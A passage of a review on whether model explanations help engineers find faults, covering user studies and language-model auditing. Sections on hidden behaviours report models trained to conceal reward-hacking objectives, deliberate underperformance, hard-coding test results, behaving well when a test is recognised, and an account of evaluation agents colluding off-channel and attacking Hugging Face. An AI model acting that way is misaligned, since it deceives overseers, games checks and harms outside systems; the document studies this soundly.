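No heatmap made a statistically significant difference to either task. The largest difference was a 19-point drop among people who used SmoothGrad to choose between models. Its p-value of 0.010 narrowly missed the threshold of 0.0083 that Im and colleagues set to allow for six comparisons. The sample was small: the reported percentages fit about six people in each condition, and the 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 10 points either way. Since even a 19-point difference wasn't significant, the study could easily have missed a real gain of 10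 points, so it can't rule out a useful benefit.

The result for the idealised heatmap is harder to attribute to sample size. The heatmap almost showed the answer, yet participants who could see it while answering still got about a quarter of the questions wrong in the first task and a third in the second. They interpreted it in widely different ways. In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, people could use the highlighted path at once because they already knew that a path can't cross a wall. Participants in this study had to work out what a pattern of highlights meant from 32 examples.

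Im and colleagues also report that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately, but their figures support this only in part. In the first task, 42% of those with the idealised heatmap mentioned that one model mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 17% of those without a heatmap and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or GradCAM. In the second task, explanations seem to have distracted people. Of those without heatmaps, 83% mentioned the simplest pattern, that blurring a picture never turned a "no" into a "yes", compared with 33% of those with the idealised heatmap and 12.5% of those with the real ones. The group without heatmaps had about six people, so 83% means five of them.

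People who saw heatmaps only during the examples often compared each new picture with similar earlier ones. Those who also saw heatmaps during the questions mostly tried to read each heatmap by itself. This may be why some of them missed patterns visible only across many pictures, and it suggests that engineers should read explanations in batches.

### Correcting a model through its explanations

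The order in which an engineer reads a batch of explanations might affect her judgement. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's successes first later relied on it too much, while people who saw its errors first underestimated it. This would matter for explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct a model's explanations and the model then trains on the corrections.

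Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested for such an effect with online participants. Each person saw blurred photographs of faces, with a box around the area that had supposedly led a classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier was fictional, so the researchers could decide when it would make mistakes.

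In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs, and the box was right in 60% of them. For one group, the share of right boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The order made almost no difference to the quality of the corrections. On average, people's boxes covered 76% of the face in the rising and falling groups and 75% in the constant group. Order had its clearest effect when the box was wrong and the face was hard to make out. In those cases, the rising group, which had seen most of the errors early, agreed less with the wrong box, with an average overlap of 19% against 24% in the other two groups.

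In the second experiment, 354 people did two sessions, with a supposed update of the model in between. The model's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group, and the second session was the same for everyone. In the second session, all three groups covered 78% of the face on average, and their agreement with the model didn't depend on what they had seen in the first. Order had a very small effect on how well they corrected wrong boxes (68% to 70%).

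With samples this large, a big order effect is unlikely, at least in this task. But anyone can see whether a box surrounds a face, so participants could judge each explanation without relying on their impression of the model. The order may matter more when an engineer has to judge a vague heatmap of a lung. Difficulty mattered far more than order in these experiments. In the first, people covered 88% of the face in easy photographs and 62% in hard ones.

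### Hidden behaviours in language models

The image classifiers in the early tests were tiny by today's standards, and engineers now have new tools for looking inside models. Since 2025, researchers have run similar tests, called auditing games, on language models. The planted fault in these games is a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the tester can question the model as well as inspect it.

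In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then searched for it, and three found it. One model and four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. In another 2025 exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, testers who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

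Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the copies not to confess, by either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the search counted as a success if any of them was right.

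Three of the tools use unusual prompts. The agent can have the model continue a plain piece of text, write the user's next message instead of its own, or start its reply with words the agent has chosen. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of these three tools with and without a helper model that writes many varied prompts.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
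| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chosen opening words, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools that read or change the model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. They helped most on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, the average success rate across five internal tools was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, the internal tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

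Some tools helped with particular behaviours in ways the averages don't show. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which the model showed only when a user discussed specific legislation. In one group of models, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features for regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask the right questions. But two of the prompting tools with helpers found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. No internal tool helped there, but when the model was made to write the user's message, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed this up.

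The agent often had useful evidence but still didn't reach the right answer. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. Some tools also misled the agent. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these. The results were similar for image classifiers, where heatmaps were more useful to people who already had an idea of what to look for.

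AuditBench doesn't test whether internal tools work better than searching the training data, because none of its set-ups let the agent search that data, which is often the first thing an engineer would do. It also doesn't measure how often a tool leads the agent to report a defect in a sound model, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger agent might make better use of the internal tools.

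Some methods don't require searching for the right prompt. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples. In controlled settings, this brought out hidden behaviours even though the tester didn't know what triggered them. Engineers with limited time may have to choose between this method and explanations, although the method doesn't explain anything itself. Nobody has yet compared it properly with other auditing methods.

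### When nobody planted the fault

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a natural one, because training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave traces in its internal activity. A tester can therefore look for active concepts that are unrelated to the prompt. For example, if many concepts related to Russian politics are active while the model answers a question about cooking, the model probably has a fault.

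Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested internal tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI agent pick out odd responses and edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, the parameter names "max" and "min" led Gemma-3-27B to misread a short function that generates random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

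Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a second agent, shown the conversation and a proposed edit of this kind, could estimate the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. They compared agents that saw only the conversation with agents that could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. None of the three tools improved the predictions. This result held for two target models, with agents from three companies, and after an overnight attempt to find better prompts and settings for each tool.

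The tools changed the agents' answers, but they missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one often enough to offset the cases in which they helped. In the random-number example, a tool might report that the model was representing both the parameter names and the range, but it would almost never report that the names caused the error. When an edit did change the behaviour, one tool's output stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

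This is a serious result for anyone who hopes to debug ordinary models with these tools, but the test has limits. An engineer with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens, and a full investigation by this method costs about $1 to $2. Internal tools matter most where no such experiment is possible, for example when an engineer suspects that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for those cases, but it isn't direct evidence about them. They also didn't let the agents alter the model's internal activity, because that would have been close to running the experiment.

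Planted faults may in some ways be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny what they did, whereas a classifier that relies on a hospital's mark hasn't been trained to conceal this. Their agent also had no access to the training data or to colleagues who knew how the model was made. The difficulty depends heavily on how researchers plant the fault. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of searches on the easiest type of AuditBench model and 22.2% on the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. The success rate on one set of planted faults therefore can't be used to estimate the rate on real ones.

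### From finding a fault to repairing it

The earlier estimate that an engineer avoids 25 errors for each hour she spends on explanations assumes that she would not have found the fault without them. If explanations instead raise her chance of finding it by 6.7 percentage points, as the internal tools did on the AuditBench models where they helped most, they would account for an average of only 1.7 avoided errors per hour, fewer than the 3.9 for unhurried operators. The comparison is rough, since operators can also check advice without explanations. Still, the engineer's advantage depends on explanations finding faults that simpler methods miss, and there is little evidence so far that they often do.

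The estimate also holds only if the engineer repairs the faults she finds. If her model relies on a hospital's mark, she still has to crop the mark out or collect new X-rays, retrain the model, and check that it hasn't learned another shortcut, such as the type of scanner. The tests with planted faults measure only how well people find faults. Even when Pesenti and colleagues had people correct the explanations, there was no model to update with the corrections.

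## Observation and case reports: how engineering teams use explanations

In a test with planted faults, researchers choose the tool and tell people to use it. To find out whether engineers would use explanations in their ordinary work, researchers have to watch them or ask them. But researchers who watch ordinary work can't know how many faults the engineers missed, so a few studies plant problems in a realistic task and sit beside the engineer.

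### Watching data scientists at work

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes how 11 people at a large technology company explored a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had first asked six data scientists what goes wrong in their daily work, then built those problems into the task. For example, they replaced the age of one in ten high earners with the average age, 38, as software may do when it fills in missing values, and the model's predictions then jumped at that age.

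Five participants had SHAP charts of a model made of decision trees. The other six had a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can look at every curve.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 and might not suit today | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
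| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 |
| Two features holding the same information | 3 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. The first problem hardly requires a chart to notice, and the second is a limit of the charts themselves. Participants noticed the other four in 11 of 44 chances, or a quarter. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One of them saw the jump at 38, didn't know the reason, and concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Another ran a separate statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and gave the highest confidence rating. That agreement didn't show that the data were sound, because the test and the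 chart described the same corrupted data.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but rated it about equally ready for deployment. Across all groups, roughly two-thirds gave it a favourable rating. People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and with less effort.

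Both studies show that data scientists misread explanations. Neither had a group working without a tool, so they don't show whether the explanations helped data scientists find faults. A plain histogram of ages would probably have shown the same spike at 38.

In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) got a similar result from 21 people, two-thirds of them students. Most felt that they understood the model, but only two found a planted fault using SHAP and only one using LIME. In a separate survey, experienced developers saw more use in these tools than beginners did. Weber suspects that they use explanations to confirm what they already believe. This fits the tests in which people rejected a faulty model only when they had both a warning and an explanation.

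### A more successful hour with a bird classifier

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) had more encouraging results in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*. They asked 18 practitioners to take over an intern's model that sorted photographs into ten species of bird, and to decide within an hour whether it was ready for use. The researchers had planted several faults in the model. For example, every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and the model had learned to identify the species by the cactus.

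The participants' interface offered several kinds of explanation: a table of which species the model mistook for which, heatmaps of individual photographs, and lists of the visual concepts the model used for each species. Two-thirds of them succeeded. On average they identified 3.5 faults, and a fault earned full credit only if the participant also proposed a suitable correction.

The different kinds of explanation worked together in the case of the pine grosbeak. Males are red and females yellow, and the training photographs did not fully represent the species. The table of errors showed that the model mistook many female grosbeaks for American goldfinches, which are yellow. The heatmaps and concept lists suggested that it recognised grosbeaks by the colour red, so some participants proposed separate classes for males and females. The table alone would have shown where the model failed,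 but proposing such a specific correction also required an idea of the cause.

Most participants started from visible errors. Until the researchers prompted them, they rarely considered that the model might be right for a bad reason, as it was when it recognised hooded mergansers by the surrounding water. Some assumed that the heatmap of a correct prediction must show the right features, and judged the wrong predictions against it. One participant decided from a few pictures that the model relied on colour for most species, found support for this in further pictures, and stopped looking for anything else.

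These habits matter because the most dangerous shortcuts produce correct answers during testing, so an engineer who opens only the misclassified pictures won't see them. The success rate also needs some caution, because the researchers discussed four particular failures with each participant and all 18 had the explanations. Nobody can tell how many faults they would have found with only the photographs and the table of errors.

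### Who sees the explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known account of how organisations use explanations in practice. It draws on interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams didn't use explanations, and who mostly hoped explanations would help with debugging, monitoring and audits. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used explanations.

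Machine-learning engineers were the most common audience for explanations, and they mainly used explanations of single outputs to check a model before release. They were the audience in five of the eight examples that Bhatt and colleagues list, while loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators were the audience in one each. No interviewee's organisation had deployed a global explanation.

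The interviewees also gave reasons why explanations seldom reached the people who used or were affected by a model's decisions. Some explanations took too long to compute for live use, and others might reveal private training data. Explanations also often conflicted with domain experts' judgment, and organisations generally treated the expert as correct. Such a conflict is more useful to an engineer, who can investigate it, than to an operator in the middle of a decision.

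Engineers may also be poor judges of what an operator can use. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) describes two experiments in which 194 participants on a graduate course designed explanations for a device that detects diabetic eye disease. It reports that most of the explanations would have been incomprehensible to nurses and patients. Requiring participants to follow a written policy improved compliance but did little to improve the explanations' quality. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running case study of a clinical project, likewise describes the usual explanations as technical artefacts that mean more to developers than to users.

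Bhatt and colleagues' finding is now seven years old. Labarta and colleagues repeat it in 2026, but cite only earlier literature for it. The newer studies suggest that debugging is still a leading use among people who use explanations, but that many engineering teams don't use them at all.

For *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explainability methods. Eighteen had used explanations to debug a model, and 26 said the methods had helped moderately or significantly. But 15 didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were. Respondents like these can't easily know how much an explanation helped them. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer. Practitioners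 interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) also named evaluating the quality and effectiveness of explanations as a key challenge.

Studies that recruit engineers by their job, whether or not they use explanations, have different findings. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 practitioners about how they handle failures in image models. The only debugging tool from research that they mentioned was TensorBoard, a dashboard that plots training progress. Heatmaps were the only explanations they used, although 17 of the 18 discussed models relying on the wrong features. Practitioners also tended to correct a suspected problem without first testing whether the suspicion was right. If the correction fails, they have lost the time and money spent retraining the model.

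For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and *Der Spiegel*. Seven of the nine organisations personalised their article recommendations, but nobody reported using an explainability algorithm. They debugged with internal dashboards and ad hoc methods. The practitioners in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) combined manual debugging with tools that track a model's behaviour, such as Comet ML and Weights & Biases. Some relied more on print statements, structured logs and small-scale tests. One had a script that wrote the details of every failure into a table, and another asked ChatGPT to write debugging code.

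All these samples are small, and most were recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so they can't be used to estimate what share of engineers use explanations. They do show that most deployed explanations can go to engineers even if most engineers never open one, which a common reading of Bhatt and colleagues misses.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

Some of the strongest evidence for engineers' use of explanations comes from reports of particular faults. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. Another model, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

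Doctors knew this was medically absurd and could explain the pattern. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home the people whom intensive care had been saving. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could see what else it had learned, so the project team decided not to use it on patients.

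Caruana and colleagues later trained a form of GAM on pneumonia data and found the asthma effect again, now visible as a single term. A doctor can delete such a term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the score, without changing the rest of the model. Editing the term after training is safer than removing asthma from the data beforehand, because a model trained without that feature could learn the same pattern from related ones, such as an inhaler prescription.

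Ordinary error analysis couldn't have found this fault. The patients with asthma in the test data had also received intensive care, so the low predictions for them were accurate, and correcting the asthma term might even lower the measured accuracy. The explanation alone revealed the fault, but it came from a model that people could read, and nobody had explained the neural network. The confirmation came from doctors who knew how hospitals admit patients, not from an experiment on the model.

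### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues studied an image classifier in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016) and again in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019). The classifier recognised horses in a standard set of photographs about as well as a deep neural network did. The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the model to divide the output score among the pixels. In many horse pictures, the heatmap highlighted a photographer's copyright tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs.

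A highlight can be a false alarm, so they tested whether the classifier relied on the tag. It no longer recognised the horse when they removed the tag, and it reported a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car. An engineer who wants to repair this can crop or paint over the tags, retrain the model, and repeat both tests.

The test photographs carried the same tags, so the model's accuracy on them did not reveal the fault. The heatmap helped by suggesting that the model used the tag, since anyone who already suspected this could run the experiment without a heatmap. A person browsing the horse photographs might also have noticed the tag, but would have had less reason to think that the model used it. The shortcut was also present in many of the pictures for which the researchers made heatmaps, a condition that matters in the tests with planted marks.

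Reading thousands of heatmaps is slow, so the 2019 paper describes a way to group similar ones automatically. An engineer can then look at a few examples from each group. Heatmaps that highlight the corner of horse pictures form their own group, which is easier to notice than one odd heatmap among hundreds.

### The COVID-19 models and the X-ray's edges

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, examined models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays, of the kind many groups published early in the pandemic. The training X-rays of infected patients often came from different sources than those of uninfected patients. The models did almost perfectly on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals.

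This time the researchers suspected a problem because of an ordinary test, and then used explanations to look for causes. The heatmaps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the borders of the image, and the position of the shoulders. The researchers also trained a second network to alter an X-ray until it resembled the other class, and this network changed some of the same features. When they edited such regions directly, the model's output changed.

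The sources differed in so many ways that cropping out the letters wouldn't be enough. It would be better to collect X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals, then test on hospitals whose images weren't used in training. An engineer who knew where the two sets of images came from could have recommended this without seeing a heatmap. The explanations made the case more concrete and showed why a simple fix would probably fail, but the external test did the most to expose the fault.

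### Why famous cases flatter explanations

These cases are well known because the search succeeded, and few people publish a search that found nothing. Suppose that explanations help engineers find a real fault in 50 of 1,000 searches, and that engineers publish one in five successes but only one in 500 failures. The literature would then contain ten successes and about two failures, although 95% of the searches had failed. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why published cases can establish that explanations sometimes help engineers find serious faults, but not how often.

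Many teams may never look for the cause of a model's error. In Help Net Security's March 2026 interview *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*, Christian Debes, head of data analytics and AI at SPRYFOX, says that most teams log a confident error, perhaps add it to a test set, and move on. His own team first asks whether the problem arose in training or in use, then looks for similar failures, then checks whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and turns to explanations last. This is one manager's opinion, but the order makes sense because the earlier steps take little effort and narrow down which outputs are worth explaining.

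### Faults in products built on language models

Many companies now build products on a language model that another company runs. They can change the prompt and the documents the model receives, but they can't inspect its internal activity. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, most of them in this position. The practitioners could collect plenty of evidence that a product was failing, but often couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the prompt, the model, or retrieval, the step that fetches documents for the model.

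An experiment that changes one component at a time can separate these causes better than an attribution over words can. Suppose a company chatbot gives the wrong number of holiday days. The engineer can paste the correct page of the staff handbook into the prompt and ask again several times, since the answers vary from run to run. If the answers are now right, retrieval is probably the cause. If they are still wrong, she can reword the instructions, and then try another model.

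Finding the source of an error is harder when several AI agents pass work to one another. *XAgen* (2025) reports interviews with 12 practitioners in one multinational organisation, who found the existing logs and interfaces difficult to use. One observed that agents carry on after a step has gone wrong. The visible error may then appear long after its cause, and an explanation of the final output would describe only the last agent's part, so these engineers first need to find the step that went wrong.

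### Diagnosis from inside a language model

Companies that train their own models can look inside them for the causes of bad behavior. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Models trained on bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity before and after this training. One feature that had become more active was also strongly active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they called it a "toxic persona" feature.

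They tested whether the feature caused the harmful answers by changing its activity directly. Strengthening it made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it made an affected model give fewer. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely removed the problem.

Ordinary questioning had already exposed the harmful answers, and an engineer might well try retraining on good examples without knowing about any feature. The internal analysis added a plausible cause and a possible early warning, because the feature could become more active even when a model had been trained on too little bad data to fail the behavioural test. Such a warning would be valuable provided that it doesn't also go off for models without the problem.

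Anthropic used internal features to investigate test recognition in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model. During tests for misconduct, the model's output often included remarks that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. The researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test and ran the scenarios again. In some cases, misconduct increased. Testers can also make the scenarios more realistic, but they can't be sure that the model won't still recognise a test. Karvonen and colleagues wrote that internal tools matter most in cases like this, although their own results with such tools were poor. Suppressing internal activity can also disturb a model in unrelated ways, so researchers need to suppress something irrelevant as a comparison.

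Both reports come from the companies that built the models. A third company, Google DeepMind, has published a prominent negative result. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the detector's training data. A simple linear classifier on the model's raw internal activity did better than classifiers built on the autoencoder's features, and the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Since the better method also used the model's internal activity, the result counts more against translating that activity into features a person can name than against examining it at all.

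The expertise these methods require is another obstacle. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), users need a deep understanding of model internals and familiarity with specialised software, so people rarely adopt the methods when something simpler is available. A company with an interpretability team can meet these requirements more easily than the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed.

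### Tracing behaviour back to the training data

Training-data attribution looks for the cause of an output in the examples from which the model learned. This suits engineers, who can remove or correct a bad example. The standard definition compares two versions of the model:

τ = (error on the test case without the training example) − (error on the test case with it)

Suppose a model's error on one X-ray is 0.40, and rises to 0.45 when the engineer retrains the model without a particular image. Then τ is 0.05, which means that including the image had reduced the error. A negative τ would mean that including it had increased the error. Measuring τ for every image in a set of a million would take a million extra training runs, so practical methods such as influence functions estimate it.

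In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) asked potential users what they would want from training data attribution. After ten interviews, they identified model developers as the main audience and then surveyed 31 of them. The developers generally preferred attribution to groups of training examples rather than to single ones. They also wanted stable results and a tool that lets them follow up their own hunches.

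There is also a statistical reason to prefer groups. Removing one example from a large training set may change the model less than retraining it with a different random start, in which case the estimate of τ is mostly noise. Identifying a group can also help the engineer choose a repair. If most of the harmful examples came from one website or contractor, the engineer can remove that source. The survey recorded what developers want but didn't measure whether attribution helps them find or repair faults.

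### Troubleshooting against the clock

Unlike the engineers described so far, an on-call engineer works under time pressure when a cloud service fails. She may have software that reads logs, alerts and recent changes and suggests a root cause. She didn't build this tool and can't repair it during the outage, so she is its operator.

An explanation is more useful to an engineer the faster it lets her check the tool's suggestion. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool is right in 40% of outages and a correct suggestion saves an hour of searching. If she needs ten minutes to check each suggestion, she saves 14 minutes per outage on average (0.4 × 60 − 10). If the tool also shows the log entry and software change behind its suggestion, so that she can check it in two minutes, she saves 22 minutes. A ten-minute check saves time on average only if the tool is right more than about 17% of the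 time, compared with about 3% for a two-minute check. These calculations assume that she recognises wrong suggestions, but a convincing one could delay her by far more than ten minutes.

Satisfaction ratings are easier to find than repair times. In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023), Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues tested language models on more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft. Over 70% of the on-call engineers who rated the recommendations gave them at least three out of five for usefulness, but this doesn't show that anyone restored a service sooner.

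Meta's engineers use a platform called DrP to write their usual investigation steps as programs that can run when an alert arrives. Meta reported in 2025 that DrP cut the average time to resolve an incident by 20% to 80%. The range is wide, and the figure is Meta's own. Some of the saving also comes from gathering data automatically, which would help even if the software explained nothing.

An older test in aircraft maintenance offers a clearer comparison. In the 1990s, the US Air Force tested a portable computer that replaced paper manuals in guiding technicians through fault-finding on F-16 fighters. Teitelbaum and Orlansky (1996) analysed the results in *Costs and Benefits of the Integrated Maintenance Information System*.

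| Technicians | Correct diagnoses, paper | Correct diagnoses, computer | Average time, paper | Average time, computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics specialists | 82% | 100% | 149 minutes | 124 minutes |
| General technicians | 69% | 99% | 176 minutes | 124 minutes |

The general technicians gained the most and worked as fast as the specialists once they had the computer. The effect was large and measured on real equipment, but the computer combined instructions, diagnostic advice and parts ordering. Like Meta's figures, the trial measured a whole system and didn't compare versions with and without explanations. It therefore supports giving technicians good diagnostic aids, but doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on telling them why the aid flagged a particular part.

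Even with the computer, a diagnosis took about two hours on average, but the maintenance engineer with an aircraft at the gate has half an hour. Before departure, he may only be able to use a brief reason that he can check at the valve itself, such as a pressure reading.

### Investigating after an incident

An investigator has more time than the on-call engineer but can't choose the case, and must first establish what the system did. Labarta and colleagues describe a practitioner who uses LIME to debug a medical model but can't trace which version produced a problematic result. If the hospital has since updated the model, a new explanation of the old case may describe a different version from the one that made the decision. Investigators therefore need a record of the model version, the input and the settings, which is one reason regulators require data recording.

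In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports on the investigation in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

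The number of agents and the course of the attack are documented, but the agents' motive is inferred, so METR's "seemed" is appropriate. An agent's written reasoning may not accurately describe the process that produced its actions. Messages between agents are somewhat better evidence, because other agents read them and may act on them. Even a message that misstates its sender's reasons can help cause what the receivers do next.

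One person would need more than 580 hours to read 70,000 items at 30 seconds each, so an investigation of this size needs software to sort them, and any AI used for this can make its own errors. Investigators could also test a proposed motive by running the same agents in a sealed copy of the evaluation, telling half of them exactly how the scoring works, and counting how many in each half still try to break out. If curiosity about the scoring drove the attack, the informed agents should attempt it less often.

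## Online experiments: explanations under time limits

The theory used invented figures, in which a rushed operator catches a fifth of the wrong advice instead of half. Online experiments can measure the actual drop. Researchers, who know the right answer to every case, pay people to make the same decisions with or without an explanation and with or without a clock on the screen. Participants usually do a proxy task, a simplified task that stands in for the real decision, such as a logic puzzle instead of a diagnosis.

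### Results without a clock

Most of these experiments set no time limit, and in those experiments explanations have done little to improve people's accuracy. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, asked people to predict whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some people decided alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. The predictions tended to make people more accurate, but the explanations gave no clear further benefit. People could tell the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones to some extent, and the explanations didn't make them significantly better at it.

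*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Explanations made no significant difference. This makes a large general benefit from explanations unlikely, but an average over such varied tasks can hide explanations that helped in some and did harm in others.

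Newer explanations written by language models haven't changed this much. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), they made people rely more on the AI's predictions but did not make people's decisions more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. Persuasive explanations also made response times longer and more variable. This makes them a poor choice for an operator, who loses time and catches no more errors.

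### Fluent explanations and recovery from errors

An explanation that leaves average accuracy unchanged could still help when the AI is wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separately measured error recovery, or how often people reach the right answer despite a wrong prediction. Their participants were university students who earned 10 shekels for each correct answer. The paper describes no time limit.

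In one study, 100 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options, with help from an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. Students who read a language model's explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, and students who saw a probability for each option recovered from 37.5%. This gap comes from two groups of 20 students who each faced four errors, so it is weaker evidence against fluent explanations than single answers from 160 people would be. In the revised analysis, it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.055).

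Another weakness of the comparison is that one group's errors may have been easier to spot than another's. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from a specialised network trained on such puzzles. The researchers also chose each group's puzzles separately, so that every group saw six right predictions and four wrong ones.

A smaller study by Cohen and colleagues showed the AI's answer and its explanation separately. The 27 students gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw the explanation. The analysis covered 206 cases in which the student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, students were right 34% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62% after they saw it. The students' initial confidence seems to have mattered more. The least confident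 students adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident.

Questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, gave a different result. Among 80 students, those who read explanations by ChatGPT-5 were the most accurate and recovered from the most errors, ahead of those who had expert-written explanations or probabilities. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal question better than a visual one. The probabilities were also less informative here, because the model often assigned high probabilities to its wrong answers.

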